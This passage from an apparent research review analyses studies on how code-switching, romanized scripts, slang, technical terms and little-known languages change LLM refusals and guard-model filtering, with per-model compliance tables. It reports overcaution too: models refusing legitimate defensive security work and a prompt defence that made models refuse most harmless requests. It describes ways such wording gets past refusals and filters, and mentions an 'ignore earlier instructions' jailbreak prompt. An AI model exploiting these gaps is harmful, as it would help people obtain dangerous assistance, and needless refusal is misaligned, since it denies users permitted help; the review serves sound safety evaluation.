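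Models have some familiarity with Latin spellings of other languages. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) examined models while they converted text between scripts and found romanized pieces of words in the later layers, before the model settled on the output script. Ambiguous spelling is therefore a more likely cause of misreading than the Latin alphabet itself.

Code-switching can also replace the words a refusal depends on. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to three small models, first in one language and then mixed with English. Averaged over ten languages, the rate of harmful replies rose from 9.2% to 67.6% for a Phi model, from 27.8% to 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.2% to 72.1% for Mistral 7B.

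These increases are far larger than any that plain dialect produced, though there are reasons to doubt their size. The single-language rates all match whole numbers of replies out of 74, but most of the mixed-language rates do not, so the two sets of rates may not cover the same requests. GPT-4o was also the only judge of the replies.

To explain the increase, Banerjee and colleagues estimated how strongly each word of a request influenced the reply. In a Hindi-English example, the score for the word meaning "destruction" fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in the mixed version. They conclude that the model no longer recognised the harm. But these scores depend on the reply as well as the request. A refusal depends heavily on the harmful word, while a compliant reply draws on other words too, so the lower score could be a result of compliance rather than its cause.

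### One request in three forms of Bangla

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired test set of 2,049 prompts, each written in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. A translation model romanized the prompts, and a program made the mixed versions by replacing about 40% of the words. Nobody checked the results by hand, and the mixed sentences can break the rules that bilingual speakers follow when mixing languages.

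Each prompt is labeled safe, offensive, harmful or severe. Safe prompts are mostly customer complaints about products. Offensive prompts contain insults or prejudice but don't ask for help with anything harmful, so a model should answer them usefully. Harmful and severe prompts do ask for help with something harmful, and a model should refuse them or redirect the user safely. The researchers had six models label every prompt and, in a separate test, reply to the 1,351 unsafe prompts, meaning those labeled offensive, harmful or severe. Two judge models scored the replies, and a third settled disagreements.

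| Average of six models | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts labelled safe | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Appropriate replies | 78.3% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Harmful compliance | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |

Code-mixing had little effect, whether the added words were English, Hindi or Urdu. Romanization harmed labelling and the replies considerably more, yet average harmful compliance fell slightly. The reason is clear from the results for individual models.

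| Model | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, romanized | Good replies to offensive prompts, Bangla script | Good replies to offensive prompts, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
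| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

For the first four models, average harmful compliance rose from 35.8% to 41.1%. They still answered offensive prompts about as well as before, so they could evidently read romanized Bangla. For Command A+ and TigerLLM (built for Bangla), harmful compliance fell by nearly half, but good replies to offensive prompts fell by more than half. Kabir and colleagues infer that these two models failed to understand the text.

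Excessive refusal is unlikely to explain Command A+'s poor score on offensive prompts, because the model labelled 91.7% of all romanized prompts safe. It complied less when prompts were in Latin letters, but its appropriate replies to harmful and severe prompts also became less frequent, so the lower compliance does not come from better judgement.

The same written form was thus a near-distribution input for four models and closer to a far-distribution input for the other two. Averaging all six hides a loss of safety in the models that could read the text. The loss was clearest in GPT-4.1 mini, whose rate of appropriate replies to severe prompts fell from 68.3% to 51.9%. It also wrote political misinformation when asked in romanized Bangla, after refusing the same request in Bangla script.

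Partial misreading may contribute even in these four models. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, doesn't distinguish long vowels from short ones, and uses "s" for several consonants. Kabir and colleagues suspect this ambiguity led models to sometimes answer a different question or mistake an unsafe request for a harmless one.

The absolute rates of harmful compliance are probably overestimates. The two judge models agreed on whether a reply complied only 48.2% of the time, largely because they treated partial or redirecting answers differently. On a graded scale, between 5% and 22% of replies to harmful and severe prompts gave substantial help. The judges agreed on whether a reply was appropriate 81.9% of the time, which makes that measure more reliable. The difference between the two groups of models also appears on that measure.

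The models' labels don't always match their refusals here, as with the altered images that GPT-4o-mini refused without calling them harmful. In Bangla script, the models labelled nearly half of the unsafe prompts safe but replied appropriately to more than three quarters of them. Even so, models that labelled prompts better in a given form also tended to reply better (correlation 0.84). If each model had first labelled a request and refused it when the label was "harmful" or "severe", harmful compliance would have fallen by only about five points in each form.

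### Filters that see only the request

Guard models also did worse on romanized Bangla. PolyGuard, a multilingual model, missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters. IndicGuard, also multilingual, missed 30.3% and 62.9%. A small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms missed at most 1%.

Llama Guard 3 was much worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones when the Bangla was romanized. It missed slightly fewer unsafe prompts (51.8%, compared with 57.3% in Bangla script), but it flagged 19.8% of the safe ones, compared with 1.0% in Bangla script. Its d′, a signal detection measure of how well it separates the two, fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. Most of the safe prompts were product complaints, and filters might raise even more false alarms on everyday questions about medicine or crime.

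All of this text was rewritten automatically, whereas people wrote the prompts in *Going PLACES*. Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where participants looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Participants could write in the language they preferred, and about a fifth of their prompts switched language within a sentence. The researchers ran these mixed prompts through two safety filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, then translated the non-English parts into English and ran the prompts again.

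| Filter decision | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Unsafe only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe only when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |

Of the prompts flagged in English, about 39% passed ShieldGemma and about 25% passed Perspective API when written in mixed language. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-switching can get past filters. The last row of the table weakens that conclusion, because nearly as many prompts changed in the opposite direction. For example, a filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" but passed it once the word became "rope". Perspective API flagged 20.9% of the prompts in English and 20.6% in mixed form.

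Code-switching made these filters inconsistent, but only slightly more likely overall to let prompts through. We can't tell from the decisions alone which version of a prompt each filter judged correctly, and the automatic translation may have changed some meanings. Many of the prompts were also harmless as text and caused harm only through the picture, and a text filter can hardly detect that kind of harm in any language.

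### Spoken requests in two languages

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested code-switching in speech. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, had them translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and combined the languages in pairs. Native speakers checked the translations, the mixed sentences and the synthetic recordings. They then gave the recordings to nine audio models, most of which take speech directly as input. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies to harmful requests into refusals, deflections and harmful compliance. The last column leaves out deflections, as a rough way to count only requests that the model engaged with.

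| Form of the harmful request | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful compliance | Compliance without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Mixed with English | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Mixed without English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 23.1% |

Mixing English with another language had little effect. In mixtures without English, refusal fell by nearly 12 points, and deflection rose more than compliance did. Compliance rose by an estimated 4.5 points, or 6.4 points if deflections are excluded.

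Some of the increase probably comes from the absence of English rather than from the mixing. The one-language average includes English, which typically had the lowest compliance of the five languages. Comparing mixtures without English to single languages other than English would better isolate the effect of mixing, and would probably show a smaller increase.

The models that were safest on single-language prompts had the largest relative increases, as the formula predicts for well-trained models. When prompts changed from one language to a mixture without English, compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.7% to 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.6% to 14.2% for Gemma 3n. Voxtral's rate rose only from 46.8% to 49.8%.

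### Did the models understand the recordings?

The 100 harmless requests, which were translated and mixed in the same way, are the best check of comprehension. Helpful replies to them fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in mixtures without English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so understanding got worse. That alone should have reduced harmful compliance, but harmful compliance rose. Refusal must therefore have weakened enough to outweigh the loss of understanding.

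These figures also help show whether the models became less willing to refuse in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The remaining replies to harmless requests, which must be mostly refusals, made up about 24.5% in one language and 27.6% in mixtures without English. So the models refused fewer harmful requests but no fewer harmless ones. With deflections left out, d′, a measure of how well the models separated the two, falls from about 1.6 to 1.2. This is a rough estimate from the average of nine quite different models, and partly misheard requests could account for some of the fall. Still, it suggests that the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more willing to answer everything.

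Ceccatelli and colleagues also gave the models standard tests of spoken mathematics, transcription and topic recognition in each of the five languages. Voxtral solved 72.9% of the mathematics problems and came second in topic recognition, yet it complied with harmful requests most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97.9% and complied least often. Since both models understood speech fairly well, poor comprehension can't explain why one complied ten times as often as the other. However, these tests used one language at a time, so they give little evidence of how well each model followed mixed speech.

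SALMoNN was the only model that complied less with harmful requests in mixtures without English. Its compliance fell from 24.8% to 10.7%, while its refusals rose from 72.0% to 84.3%. Greater caution is an unlikely explanation, because SALMoNN also solved just 2.2% of the mathematics problems, transcribed almost nothing correctly and refused 61.8% of the harmless requests in one language. It seems to refuse much of what it can't follow, so even an explicit refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised harm. Among the other eight models, average harmful compliance rose from 15.3% to 22.2%, and every model got worse.

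The fall in refusals is more certain than the split between deflection and compliance. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on 85% of a sample of 180 replies, but on only 76.7% of the replies to German-Italian mixtures. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or harmful compliance. Refusal and compliance were confused in only 0.6% of comparisons.

### Added nonsense and a costly defence

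In a further test, the researchers added real-sounding nonsense words to the requests while keeping all the original words. Averaged across the languages and mixtures, harmful compliance rose from 18.4% with no nonsense words to 20.3%, 22.5% and 24.6% as their number grew to half the length of the request. Refusal fell from 76.2% to 63.4%. The models seldom gave the nonsense words a harmful meaning, and GPT-4o replaced nearly all of them with real words. The added words apparently weakened refusal without making the requests more harmful.

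Average harmful compliance kept rising, but there may be a peak in the results for two models. With the most nonsense added, Voxtral's harmful compliance on single-language inputs rose from 46.8% to 62.4%, and Audio Flamingo's rose from 23.6% to 36.2%. In mixtures without English, the same addition left Voxtral at about 49% and lowered Audio Flamingo from 27.8% to 25.3%. For these models, mixing languages and adding nonsense words together produced less harmful compliance than adding nonsense words alone. Both models also deflected more often as nonsense increased, which fits a loss of comprehension. SALMoNN's compliance fell with every addition, from 17.7% to 9.1%.

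Ceccatelli and colleagues then tried a defence that needed no training. They instructed each model to restate unclear speech as a clear request in English and to check what the speaker wanted before replying. Averaged over the nine models, harmful compliance fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, but helpful replies to harmless requests fell from 63.9% to 19.0%. With the instruction, GPT-4o refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones (89.3% and 88.2%). Compliance rose in Gemini 2.5 Pro and SALMoNN. The instruction mostly made the models refuse or deflect more often and did little to help them recognise harm.

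### Which words carry the refusal

A mixed-language prompt can have its foreign words in the request part or in the content, which is the part that can make the prompt harmful. In "Write a guide to fixing bicycles", "Write a guide" is the request part and "fixing bicycles" is the content. Zhou and colleagues, whose comprehension check on Gemini 2.5 Flash was described earlier, compared translating each part in 190 harmful prompts. The table gives harmful compliance for translations into Spanish.

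| Model | All English | Request part in Spanish | Harmful content in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, translating the harmful content at least doubled harmful compliance, and translating the request part as well added almost nothing. For Gemini and Mistral, translating the request part alone had almost no effect. All these models process Spanish well, so the pattern is hard to attribute to poor comprehension. It fits the idea that refusal depends partly on the harmful content appearing in familiar words.

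Refusal rates, the main measure, show a similar but less certain pattern. Gemini refused less often when the harmful content was the translated part, by the 5.3 points mentioned earlier for each language. In Spanish, the gap was also 5.3 points for DeepSeek, 13.7 for Mistral and 0.5 for GPT-5.4-mini. In Chinese, it was −0.5 points for DeepSeek, 2.6 for Mistral and 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

None of the Gemini and DeepSeek gaps remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Mistral's Spanish gap did, but the researchers added that model only after seeing the first results. A comparison averaged over all the language combinations gives firmer support. In it, translating the harmful content lowered Gemini's refusals by 8.3 points in Chinese and 6.7 in Spanish, and DeepSeek's by 6.3 in Spanish. All three drops remained significant after the correction. Translating the request part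 had no detectable effect in either model.

Length could explain part of this. In Chinese, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the request part 5.3, so translating the content put more foreign text in the sentence than translating the request did. A test with parts of equal length would separate the two explanations.

*Minionese*, which Zhou and colleagues cite as the closest earlier design, covers many more languages. It pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and translates only the words that differ, leaving the rest in English. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of the harmful requests when those words were in Yoruba and 85% when they were in Zulu. Aya Expanse 8B failed to refuse 62% in both languages. When the researchers translated the full requests into Korean and wrote them in the Latin alphabet, the two models failed to refuse 98%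 to 99% of them.

These rates are a poor measure of harmful compliance because the study counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a model couldn't interpret the Zulu words and wrote something harmless about the English ones, that reply would count too. The study removed incoherent replies, but it checked mainly their language, length and characters, so an off-topic reply in good English would pass.

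*Minionese* also proposes that romanization destroys the model's internal signal of harm, while code-switching disrupts how the model identifies the language. But its main measurements of activations come from fully translated requests, so they don't test either explanation. The study also never translates only the harmless surrounding words, so it can't show that the position of the foreign words matters.

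### Lower compliance under a fixed format

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in the opposite direction. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found what they call jailbreak success in 75.5% of cases in the languages' usual scripts, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% when lines in the two scripts alternated. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, most in Urdu (by 43 percentage points) and least in Tamil (by 23).

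But the underlying tasks in this test were harmless. The test used ordinary Wikipedia text with added instructions typical of jailbreak prompts, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The models had to answer in a fixed format and state whether they would comply, refuse or abstain. Complying still counted as a successful jailbreak, and an answer in a broken format counted as abstaining. A lower jailbreak rate on romanized text could therefore mean that a model was more cautious with it, or that it couldn't read the text or keep to the format.

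The fixed format itself strongly affected refusals. When harmless requests came without jailbreak instructions, GPT-4o refused 65.4% of them if it had to use the format and none if it could answer freely. In free text, nearly every model complied with almost all of the tasks that included jailbreak instructions.

The effect of romanization also varied widely between models, from a fall of 63.6 points for Gemma 2 9B to one of 9.2 points for GPT-4o and almost none for two others. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the falls largely to how tokenizers split the text, but the correlations they report are around 0.3, which would account for only about a tenth of the variation.

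They compared the scripts only under the fixed format, so it is unclear whether romanization would lower harmful compliance in the same models' ordinary replies. When Kabir and colleagues let models reply freely to harmful requests, romanization lowered compliance only in Command A+ and TigerLLM, which also stopped giving useful answers to most of the offensive prompts.

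## Slang and technical vocabulary

A single slang or technical word can determine the meaning of a sentence that is otherwise in standard English. A plumber might ask, "How do I sweat a copper fitting?", where "sweat" means to solder with a torch. A model might not know this use of the word and have to guess. It might know the trade meaning but choose the everyday one and explain how to stop condensation. Or it might understand the question, conclude from the wording that the writer is a professional, and leave out the fire warning it would give a beginner.

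We can call these failures an *unknown word*, a *wrong sense* and an *inferred purpose*. The first two are failures of comprehension, so they lower I in the formula A = I × (1 − r) × q. An inferred purpose leaves I high and changes r, the conditional refusal rate. If slang and jargon weaken safety mainly through inferred purposes, they are poor evidence that partial understanding causes safety failures.

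Misunderstanding a single word leads to harmful compliance only under narrow conditions. A model that mistakes a drug's street name for an ordinary object will usually write about the object, which doesn't help someone who wants the drug. The reply can do harm only if the rest of the request gives the model enough information to answer usefully but not enough to recognize the harm.

### Drug slang and the words around it

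Many slang words for opioids also have an everyday meaning. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, and "fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could tell if Twitter posts containing such words referred to opioids. The table is calculated from the paper's published counts. Precision is the share of a model's opioid-related labels that were correct, and recall is the share of opioid-related posts that it found.

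| Model | "Fenty": precision | "Fenty": recall | "Smack": precision | "Smack": recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Only 28 of the 5,895 "smack" posts were about opioids, so the models did well to find most of them with few false alarms. Gemini's low precision comes from 45 posts, and the human annotator was unsure about 25 of those.

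The researchers then simulated new slang. They took 80 opioid posts and 80 unrelated posts that used the same ambiguous words, and replaced each of those words with the name of a Pokémon. With the original words, every model had classified at least 90% of the posts correctly. With the invented slang, the models almost never flagged an unrelated post (average precision 0.981), but they missed about 33 of the 80 opioid posts (average recall 0.587).

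The surrounding words were enough to reveal the drug meaning in more than half of the posts. Some misses probably occurred because the model could not interpret the word, and others because it chose the wrong meaning. Models strongly associate Pokémon names with the game, so they may have interpreted some posts as being about it. A newly coined word would not have an existing meaning to cause this confusion, though much real slang also reuses existing words.

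The test conditions also favoured the models. The instructions described the model as an expert in online slang, included a direct question about opioids and had it reason before answering. A person who makes a request in slang gives no such hints. The labels are also imperfect. A second annotator agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.56), and in one post all four models identified a likely drug reference that the first annotator had missed.

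Context also does most of the work in systems built specifically to detect drug jargon. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, explain why lists of forbidden words fail. A list misses terms that appear after someone compiles it, and it flags harmless uses of words such as "speed". Their system, JEDIS, starts from 46 unambiguous drug names and collects forum sentences that contain them. It hides the name in each sentence and trains a small language model to judge from the remaining words whether the hidden word was a drug. This part of the system never sees the name, so it can't simply memorise the list. A separate part looks at the word as used in the sentence, and JEDIS combines the two estimates:

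p = αp_c + (1 − α)p_w

Here p_c is the probability of a drug meaning based on the context alone, p_w is the probability based on the word in its context, and α is a learned weight. On average, JEDIS found 4.23 times as many different drug terms as methods based on word lists. Song and colleagues also found that prompting a general language model worked poorly. It worked well in a later study by Carpenter and colleagues, which used stronger models and asked an easier question, about the whole post instead of one word in it.

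Models have more trouble with the slang of small, closed groups. For *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), Okatsu, Takada and colleagues picked 100 hard messages from cybercrime chats on Discord, a messaging service. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fully understood 37 of them without context and 58 when also given the 20 messages before and after. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved from 33 to 41 with the same context. Graduate students understood about three without context and five with it, but 63 when they could search the web and read the whole channel.

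Most of the models' errors came from not knowing a word or choosing the wrong sense. They failed on abbreviations and terms that only the group used, and they took coded words literally when the literal reading made sense. Altered spelling caused less trouble, which fits the results on typing errors. The messages date from 2023 and the models from 2025, so the models didn't fail only because the slang was new. Okatsu and colleagues chose the messages because they were difficult, so the models probably understand ordinary slang better than they understood these messages.

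### Replies to requests in slang

These studies asked models to classify or interpret text, not to answer it. Few studies have measured how models reply to harmful requests in slang. The main source is *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 requests covering 44 kinds of harm, each rewritten in 20 ways. *SORRY-Bench* reports a fulfilment rate, the share of replies that give substantial help. It counts every other reply as a refusal, even if the reply is nonsense. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, for eight models when the requests used slang or technical terms.

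| Model | Plain request | Change with slang | Change with technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | +17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | +13 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | +16 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +8 |

Slang had no consistent effect, though the rate rose by about one point on average. It rose most in GPT-4o, probably the best of the eight models at understanding text, and fell only in small models. Smaller models may have misread more of the slang and so given less usable help. However, the rate rose in Llama 3 8B, which is about as small as Mistral, and Xie and colleagues did not test comprehension.

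*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 20 styles on newer models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, slang was the most effective style and raised fulfilment from 17.0% to 26.1%. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, persuasion was far more effective. The six writing styles, which include slang and technical terms, raised these two models' average fulfilment by only 0.4 and 1.7 points, respectively, over plain requests.

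The increase for GPT-5.5 is about 40 requests out of 440, which is probably too many to be chance, even though picking the worst of 20 styles exaggerates the effect. How much harm the extra replies could do is less clear, because the slang figures come from the benchmark's own judge, which is lenient. It counted 17.0% of GPT-5.5's replies to plain requests as fulfilment, while a stricter judge counted only 3.4%. GPT-5.5 returned nothing, or OpenAI's systems blocked the request, for 20.7% of the plain requests, so slang may have got past a separate filter more than it weakened the model's own refusals.

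Slang was also the worst style for VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, after Latif and colleagues gave it extra safety training. Before that training, an appeal to authority raised the model's fulfilment rate to 58.8%. Afterwards, its highest rate was 23.4%, for slang, compared with 19.0% for plain requests. Slang may be the largest remaining weakness of models that resist persuasion well, but two models are not enough to establish this.

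### Technical terms in harmful and harmless requests

In a 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, technical terms had a much more consistent effect than slang. All eight models fulfilled more unsafe requests when these contained technical terms, with an average increase of 13.5 percentage points. Poor comprehension probably isn't the cause, because the benchmark counts a confused reply as a refusal. When Xie and colleagues encoded the requests so that most models could not read them, the fulfilment rate fell by 14 to 68 points in 30 of 32 tests.

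The rise could occur because models infer a purpose from the wording, since people who write in technical terms often have a professional reason to ask. The technical version of a request may also be vaguer or milder than the original, so answering it is not necessarily a mistake. Or specialist terms may draw more detailed answers, which would raise q, the chance of a usable answer, without making refusals less likely.

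Technical vocabulary can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate, defensive purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms attackers also use, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of the rest. Both rates count vague advice as refusal.

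The models most often refused some of the most important work, including 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused none about reading system logs. These differences between tasks complicate the comparison of vocabulary. The requests with attackers' terms were not reworded versions of those without them, and a request to analyse malicious software is more likely both to contain such a term and to look dangerous for other reasons.

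Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, a defensive role or permission, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. If they reran only the refused requests, as their description suggests, some of that fall could be due to chance, because a model may answer on a second try. They also report a refusal rate of 50.0% for requests with both an attacker's term and a statement of authorisation, but based on their other figures, this rate appears to come from only about ten requests.

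Campbell and colleagues argue that the models respond more to similarity in meaning than to individual words. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, predicted refusals with a score of 0.827 (0.5 is chance), while the presence of attackers' terms and statements of authorisation scored only 0.572. But the published rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained a listed term, and that these requests made up roughly 38 of the 291 refusals. A rare feature can't predict most refusals, even if its effect is strong when it occurs, so the low score is weak evidence against an effect of single words.

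A filter can also block words that have nothing to do with security. For example, Alseelawi and Aljumaily found that everyday Iraqi words were blocked as cyber content.

### The effect of a single word

To isolate the effect of a single word, researchers have to keep the rest of the request the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* with eight open models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They took prompts that the models had previously answered and added to the end one word that was associated with harm but had no role in the request. This raised refusal by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

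One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, could often identify the added word as out of place when the researchers asked about it in a separate chat. Its refusal rate on those prompts still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position. In a related test on harmless prompts, 98.6% of its refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so the increase does not mean that the model ignored meaning. A human reader might also wonder why someone had put a violent word at the end of a harmless question.

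Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test because it should leave the request unchanged. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a word with little influence changed it by at most two points. Language models rather than people checked that the meaning stayed the same, so some of the new versions may have been slightly milder.

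The same kind of replacement in harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that translating the harmful content of a request weakens refusal more than translating the words around it. Yet the harmfulness of the replies, as scored by a guard model, rose by at most 0.04. Many of the replies that were no longer refusals evidently gave little harmful help, so the drop in refusal overstates the loss of safety. For about a quarter of these harmful prompts, no suitable synonym existed, because any word with the same meaning also named the harm.

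Zhang and colleagues traced the effect to a direction in the models' activations by comparing activations at the last tokens before the reply, after harmful words and after neutral words of the same length. Pushing the activations backward along this direction removed 41% to 92% of the rise in refusal caused by an added word, depending on the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the activation at the added word barely predicted refusal, and most of the effect arose in later layers. The word therefore seems to influence the decision after the model has processed it, which is hard to explain as a failure to recognise the word.

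They used the direction to rank 71,583 words by how strongly each one pushes Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. The ranking predicted the effect of 40 test words on new prompts well (rank correlation 0.92). Words that name a writing style were among those that lowered refusal most. Adding the ten strongest of these lowered refusal by 30 points on harmless prompts and 19 points on harmful ones. The researchers also tested six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to lower refusal, including professional, educational and defensive words. None of the groups clearly lowered it, and one raised it by 7.5 points.

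### Half-understood harm or inferred purpose

The evidence on technical vocabulary suggests that models use it to infer a user's purpose, more than that they fail to understand the harm in a request. Specialist terms raised fulfilment of harmful requests in every model that Xie and colleagues tested, whereas confusion should have produced more confused replies and less harmful help. Confusion also doesn't easily explain why Campbell and colleagues saw more refusals when users said that their work was authorised. Both results make sense if a model treats vocabulary as a clue to who is asking and why. Such a model can misjudge both malicious users who write like specialists and legitimate specialists who have to use an attacker's terms.

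Stating the user's role apparently has a different effect from writing like a specialist. In studies by Campbell and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, professional or defensive labels did not reduce refusals. Models may have learned that malicious users often claim to be professionals. Expert context can still reduce refusals, however, and *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that requests with this context lie between harmless and harmful ones in activation space. We would expect this if the model were unsure of the request's purpose, but the same result might occur if it recognised only part of the harm.

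If the main difficulty is inferring the writer's purpose, a better understanding of technical vocabulary will not solve it. A model that knows every term in a chemistry request still has to judge what the writer will do with the answer, and the wording is only weak evidence of that. Training the model to refuse requests containing specialist terms more readily would also block more of the professionals who use those terms every day.

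The drug and cybercrime studies show that models sometimes don't know a slang word or take it in the wrong sense, but no one has shown that these errors cause harmful compliance. The rises in harmful compliance in GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 could come from slang that these models only partly understood, or from a casual tone that made serious requests look like jokes. A paired test limited to slang requests that the model can restate correctly could separate the two explanations.

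## Languages the model barely knows

A small model can understand most of a sentence that contains slang, jargon or dialect, but it may recognize only a name and a few borrowed words in a request in Wolof or Lao. Such a request is far from the model's training distribution. If safety falls steadily with distance from that distribution, models should give harmful answers most often in these languages. If harmful compliance peaks at a shorter distance, they should give them less often than in a dialect or a closely related language. Researchers have reported both patterns, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count nonsensical replies.

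### How confusion passes for safety

When a model reads a language badly, its measured safety depends on how testers count off-topic or broken replies. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests in such a language. It refuses 20, gives harmful help with 15, and answers the other 65 with off-topic or broken text. A tester who labels every reply either safe or unsafe will report that 85% were safe, because the 65 off-topic or broken replies count as safe. A tester who counts only refusals as safe will report 20%. A tester who excludes those 65 will report that the model refused 57% of the time (20 of 35).

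Studies commonly label replies as safe or unsafe. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to do this for 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters. Because small models often produce repetitive or garbled text, they also measured how fluent and varied the replies were. More than a third of the models (37.3%) gave harmful replies to over half of plain, direct requests. Such a model already refuses little, so if it gives fewer harmful replies in a rare language, the cause is more likely to be poor comprehension than greater caution.

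Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) studied Hausa, which has about 77 million speakers in West Africa. Refusal rates were close to the maximum for every version of the model, including one with no safety tuning. That version looked safe because it couldn't write fluent Hausa, and the scoring presumably counted broken text as refusal. When the researchers also scored helpfulness, needless refusals and the quality of the Hausa, no version did well on everything.

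*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests in African languages, labels deflections separately. Models deflected harmless requests more often in African languages than in English, which suggests poor comprehension. Refusals of harmless requests were a worse guide to comprehension, since they were often near 50% and showed no clear gap between English and the African languages. *TukaBench* recommends reporting harmful replies and deflections together. Their combined rate was higher in languages with fewer resources, but it is in effect the share of requests that the model didn't refuse, so it can rise even if harmful replies don't.

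### Counting confused replies as failures

Unlike tests that label replies only as safe or unsafe, *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category, "incidental non-assistance", for replies that avoid harm only because they are incoherent, irrelevant or incomplete. These replies get no credit for safety. AfriGuard has 9,940 test prompts, about half of them harmful, in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The team generated the prompts in English from local scenarios, translated them by machine and had native speakers check them. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored replies to 2,500 prompts per model under these rules.

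The table gives average scores for five of the ten models, out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

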